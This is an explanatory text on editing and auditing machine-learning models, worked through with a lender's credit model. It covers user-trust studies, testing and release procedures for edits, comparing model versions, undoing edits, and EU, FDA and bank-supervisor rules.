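Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' percentiles on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model and knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory study with 288 people, only 32 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't adjust it. Among those who could, the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered, as 71 per cent chose the model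 when allowed 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 per cent when allowed only 2.

In a third study, people who could adjust a model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who had to accept them, and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Yet those who could adjust the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them. The participants changed individual forecasts rather than writing rules, but an officer's satisfaction after an edit could be just as misleading.

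Asking people for corrections can also make them trust a model less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people check 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. The system was wrong on 18 of them. Over three rounds, its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80, or fell from 90 to 70. Some participants corrected the marks and believed the system was learning from their corrections, while the rest only reported whether each answer was right. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember a mistake better when they have corrected it.

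A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), repeated the face task with 107 people, reusing some of the earlier data. According to the abstract, feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who corrected the marks did view the system's changes more negatively. Two further experiments on classifying text, with 144 and 94 people, found no significant effect of feedback on trust or perceived accuracy.

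Another result is more useful for judging an edit. The system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent in all three experiments, but on average participants thought it fell during the face task and rose during the text tasks.

The effect of asking for feedback also depends on the model's accuracy. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 people who reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. When the model was 76.5 per cent accurate, the chance to give feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. When it was 94.4 per cent accurate and people saw no explanation, those who had to name important words trusted it less than those who gave no feedback.

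Also, after reviewing the weaker model's emails, 82 per cent of participants who had given feedback expected the model to correct a particular earlier mistake, as did 53 per cent of those who had given none. An editor with the same expectation may see no need to check whether an edit worked.

### Checking an edit before release

Suppose the lender has retrained its model to follow the officer's rule and has 10,000 past applications that it didn't use for training. The rule covers 200 of them, and the old model approved 80 of those.

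Counting the cases a clause covers comes first because it takes seconds and catches gross errors. If the clause covers nobody, the table may record income in thousands, so "income > 50,000" is never true. If the clause covers 4,000 people, the officer has probably left out a condition.

The lender then runs both versions of the model on all 10,000 applications and lists every prediction that differs:

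| Change in prediction | Covered by the rule | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| From reject to approve | 112 | 90 |
| From approve to reject | 2 | 60 |
| No change | 86 | 9,650 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The edit changed more decisions for applicants outside the rule than for those it covers. Most of the changes outside the rule would not show in the number of approvals, which rose by only 30 there. A reviewer should start with the two covered applicants who lost their approval, because the rule was meant to approve the people it covers. RuleEdit's previews estimate the effect of one proposed edit, but the list of changed decisions should come from the model with every current edit in place.

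Next, the lender measures the two columns separately. Agreement with the rule rises from 40 to 95 per cent. The original labels still apply to applicants outside the rule. If 60 of the 150 changes among these applicants correct an old mistake and 90 create a new one, accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points. That may be acceptable on average, but the lender should also break the changes down by group. If 45 of the 60 people who lost their approval are self-employed, the edit has a specific fault that the lender can investigate.

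### How many covered cases a test needs

A test can miss a fault if it contains too few of the relevant cases. If an edited model is wrong about a share *e* of covered applicants, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include no error is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, the lender needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*), or roughly 3/*e*.

The officer's rule covers 2 per cent of applications, so the lender needs fifty times as many applications as covered cases:

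| True error rate among covered cases | Covered cases needed | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 2% | 149 | 7,450 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

If the lender tests 200 covered cases and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent. The test is less informative about subgroups because each has fewer cases. If only 12 of the 200 applicants are self-employed, the test has a 46 per cent chance of catching an error that affects one in twenty self-employed applicants, because 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 0.46.

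### Regression cases, silent runs and gradual release

The lender should also keep a fixed list of test applicants with expected answers, and run it after every edit. Software engineers call these regression tests, because they detect when something that used to work has stopped working. The most useful cases sit just inside and just outside the clause:

| Test applicant | Expected answer |
|---|---|
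| Aged 27, income 50,001, master's degree | Approve |
| Aged 26, income 50,001, master's degree | Same as before the edit |
| Aged 27, income 50,000, master's degree | Same as before the edit |
| Aged 27, income 60,000, no master's degree | Same as before the edit |
| Aged 45, income 60,000, master's degree, many missed payments | Whatever the officer specified in advance |

For the last row, the officer must decide whether the rule overrides a bad payment record. The developers must keep these cases out of the training data, or the model may memorise them.

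Tests on past applications can't reveal problems that occur only in new ones, so the next check is a silent run. The edited model receives live applications and the software stores its answers, but the lender keeps using the old model to make decisions. The rule should cover about 20 of 1,000 new applications. If it covers only three, the online form may have started recording "MSc" where the old files had "master's".

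A silent run can't show whether the newly approved people would repay. To find out, the lender has to release the edit, first to a small share of applicants and with a stopping point agreed in advance. Suppose 5 per cent of its usual borrowers default. By a standard calculation, the lender would need about 185 loans to newly approved borrowers to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that their default rate is 10 per cent. At 112 new approvals per 10,000 applications, a full release would produce that many loans after about 16,500 applications, but a release to a tenth of applicants would take 165,000. A small release limits the damage from a bad edit but delays its discovery. A gradual release doesn't suit an edit that implements a legal requirement, which has to apply to everyone at once.

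### Comparing the models before and after

A list of 264 changed decisions is accurate but hard to summarise. In *What Changed?* (2021), Nair, Mattetti and colleagues fit surrogate rules to both versions of a model and match each old rule with its closest new one, so that readers can see which rules differ.

The software measures the similarity of two rules in two ways. Statistical similarity is the number of cases that meet the conditions of both rules divided by the number that meet the conditions of at least one. Semantic similarity compares the conditions themselves. A pair of conditions scores 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if only the value differs, 0.25 if they share a feature but not an operator, and 0 if the features differ. The software pairs the conditions of one rule with those of the other to get the highest total score, *v*. For rules with *n* and *m* conditions, the semantic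 similarity is 2*v* / (*n* + *m*).

Suppose the surrogate's threshold moves from "age > 30" to "age > 26" while the conditions on income and education stay the same. The wording barely changes, so the semantic similarity is high, at 2 × 2.5 / 6 = 0.83. But if only 80 of the 200 people covered by the new clause are over 30, the clause covers two and a half times as many people as before, and the statistical similarity is 0.40.

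Surrogate rules can also change even when the model's predictions barely change. To keep the rules stable, Nair and colleagues penalise dropping an old rule, using the same fraction *c* that Nair later applied to users' own rules. With 10,000 cases and *c* = 0.1, the software drops an old rule only if doing so avoids about 1,000 errors. The display could therefore keep showing "age > 30" after the model has begun approving people at 27.

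To test the method on seven data sets, a program picked one rule, switched the labels of some cases that only this rule covered, and retrained the model. The comparison flagged the altered rule in almost every run when the program switched most of the labels and the penalty was small. It missed more altered rules at *c* = 0.1. This measure counts only whether the comparison flagged the altered rule, so it does not count false alarms on other rules.

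Low-fidelity rules can also make two models seem more different than they are. On income data, a random forest and an XGBoost model had accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84, but their rule sets had a similarity of only 0.44. The forest's rules matched its predictions in just 81 per cent of cases, so part of the apparent difference may come from rules that describe the forest poorly. The list of changed predictions doesn't have this weakness, so the lender should use it to check what the rules suggest.

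*Delta-Audit* (2025) compares explanations of individual predictions instead. It scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction under each model, then subtracts the old score from the new one: Δφ(*x*) = φ<sub>new</sub>(*x*) − φ<sub>old</sub>(*x*). If the officer's edit changes the contribution of job history for 28-year-olds but not that of age, the model is reaching the right answers through job history rather than age, which the officer did not intend.

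### Updates that break what users have learned

People who work with a model learn when they can rely on it, so an update can raise the model's accuracy and still worsen the decisions they make with it. Nair and colleagues cite a hospital readmissions example in which users had come to trust a model's predictions for elderly patients. An update improved overall accuracy but introduced errors for those patients.

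Suppose the lender's officers accept the model's answers for applicants over 60, where it has always been reliable, and check everyone else, catching 90 per cent of the errors:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,000 applicants over 60 | 20 | 140 |
| Errors among 9,000 other applicants | 980 | 660 |
| All model errors | 1,000 | 800 |
| Errors that reach applicants | 118 | 206 |

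The model's accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent, while the number of wrong decisions that reach applicants rises by three quarters. Telling the officers where the model has become less reliable would prevent some of this harm.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective, which made updates more compatible while keeping them accurate. A lender using this method after a policy change must first correct the labels of the cases the new policy covers. Otherwise the penalty will count each newly approved 28-year-old as a new error and work against the rule.

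### What to record

An edit outlives its author's memory of it, so the lender needs a record that someone else can act on:

| Field | Entry for the officer's rule |
|---|---|
| Author | Loan officer, city branch |
| Reason | New policy lowers the age limit from 30 to 26 |
| Clause and label | IF age > 26 AND income > 50,000 AND education = master's THEN approve |
| Evidence | Policy document, list of changed predictions, test results |
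| Approval | Credit risk manager with no stake in loan volume |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the model before and after the edit |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after release |
| Reversal | Location of the old model and the original labels |

The reason for an edit determines when it should be removed. A rule that carries out a policy should be removed when the policy ends, and a rule based on an officer's belief should be removed when repayment data contradict that belief. The expiry date counters the tendency to add rules and never remove them. The record should also specify what happens on that date, because a rule that enforces a law should trigger a review and stay active until someone has completed the review.

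### Undoing an edit

Removing an overlay rule is easy because the trained model never changed. The lender should still rerun its tests after switching the rule off, since someone may have written a later rule assuming this one was active.

A rule trained into the weights has no switch, because training spreads it over parameters that also affect everyone else. Suppose the lender trains in the officer's rule in February, adds 3,000 new cases and a second rule in March, and wants to remove the first rule in April. It has three options:

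- It can restore January's model, which also discards everything the model learned in March.
- It can retrain without the first rule, if it kept the original labels and marked the synthetic cases. The result is a new model that needs the full set of checks.
- It can train in an opposite rule, but that is another soft edit with its own spillover, and it may reject people whom January's model approved.

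GAM Changer's undo function avoids the problem for hand-edited curves, because it stores each earlier version of the curve.

Reversing an edit, even perfectly, doesn't change the decisions the model has already made. If the lender approved 500 people under the rule and later trains on those approvals, the new model will learn the rule again without anyone writing it. If the developers record which edits were active for each decision, they can find and relabel those cases. The same applies to overlays.

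### Legal and supervisory rules

Under the EU's AI Act, an edit can change who is legally responsible for a system. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and places the heaviest duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Under Article 25 of the Act's 2024 text, a company that uses a high-risk system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider of a system that wasn't high-risk if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

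A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A lender that buys a model therefore has good reason to ask whether the provider's assessment covers user-written rules. The definition refers to the whole system, so an overlay could count as a modification without changing the model.

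The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in its summary, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, that the main changes concern deadlines and supervisors' powers. An unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports a 16-month delay to the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. That moves the start of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Lenders should check the amended wording of Article 25 before relying on the 2024 text.

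The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance on AI software, a manufacturer should submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. An editing tool that lets physicians move one threshold within fixed limits would fit such a plan more easily than one that accepts any rule.

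Bank supervisors have long treated manual adjustments as evidence about the underlying model. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to track their overrides and examine the reasons for them. They warned that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means the model needs rebuilding. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 statement on model risk groups overlays and overrides as "post-model adjustments" and expects banks to document and review them. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should confirm which version is in force before designing its process.
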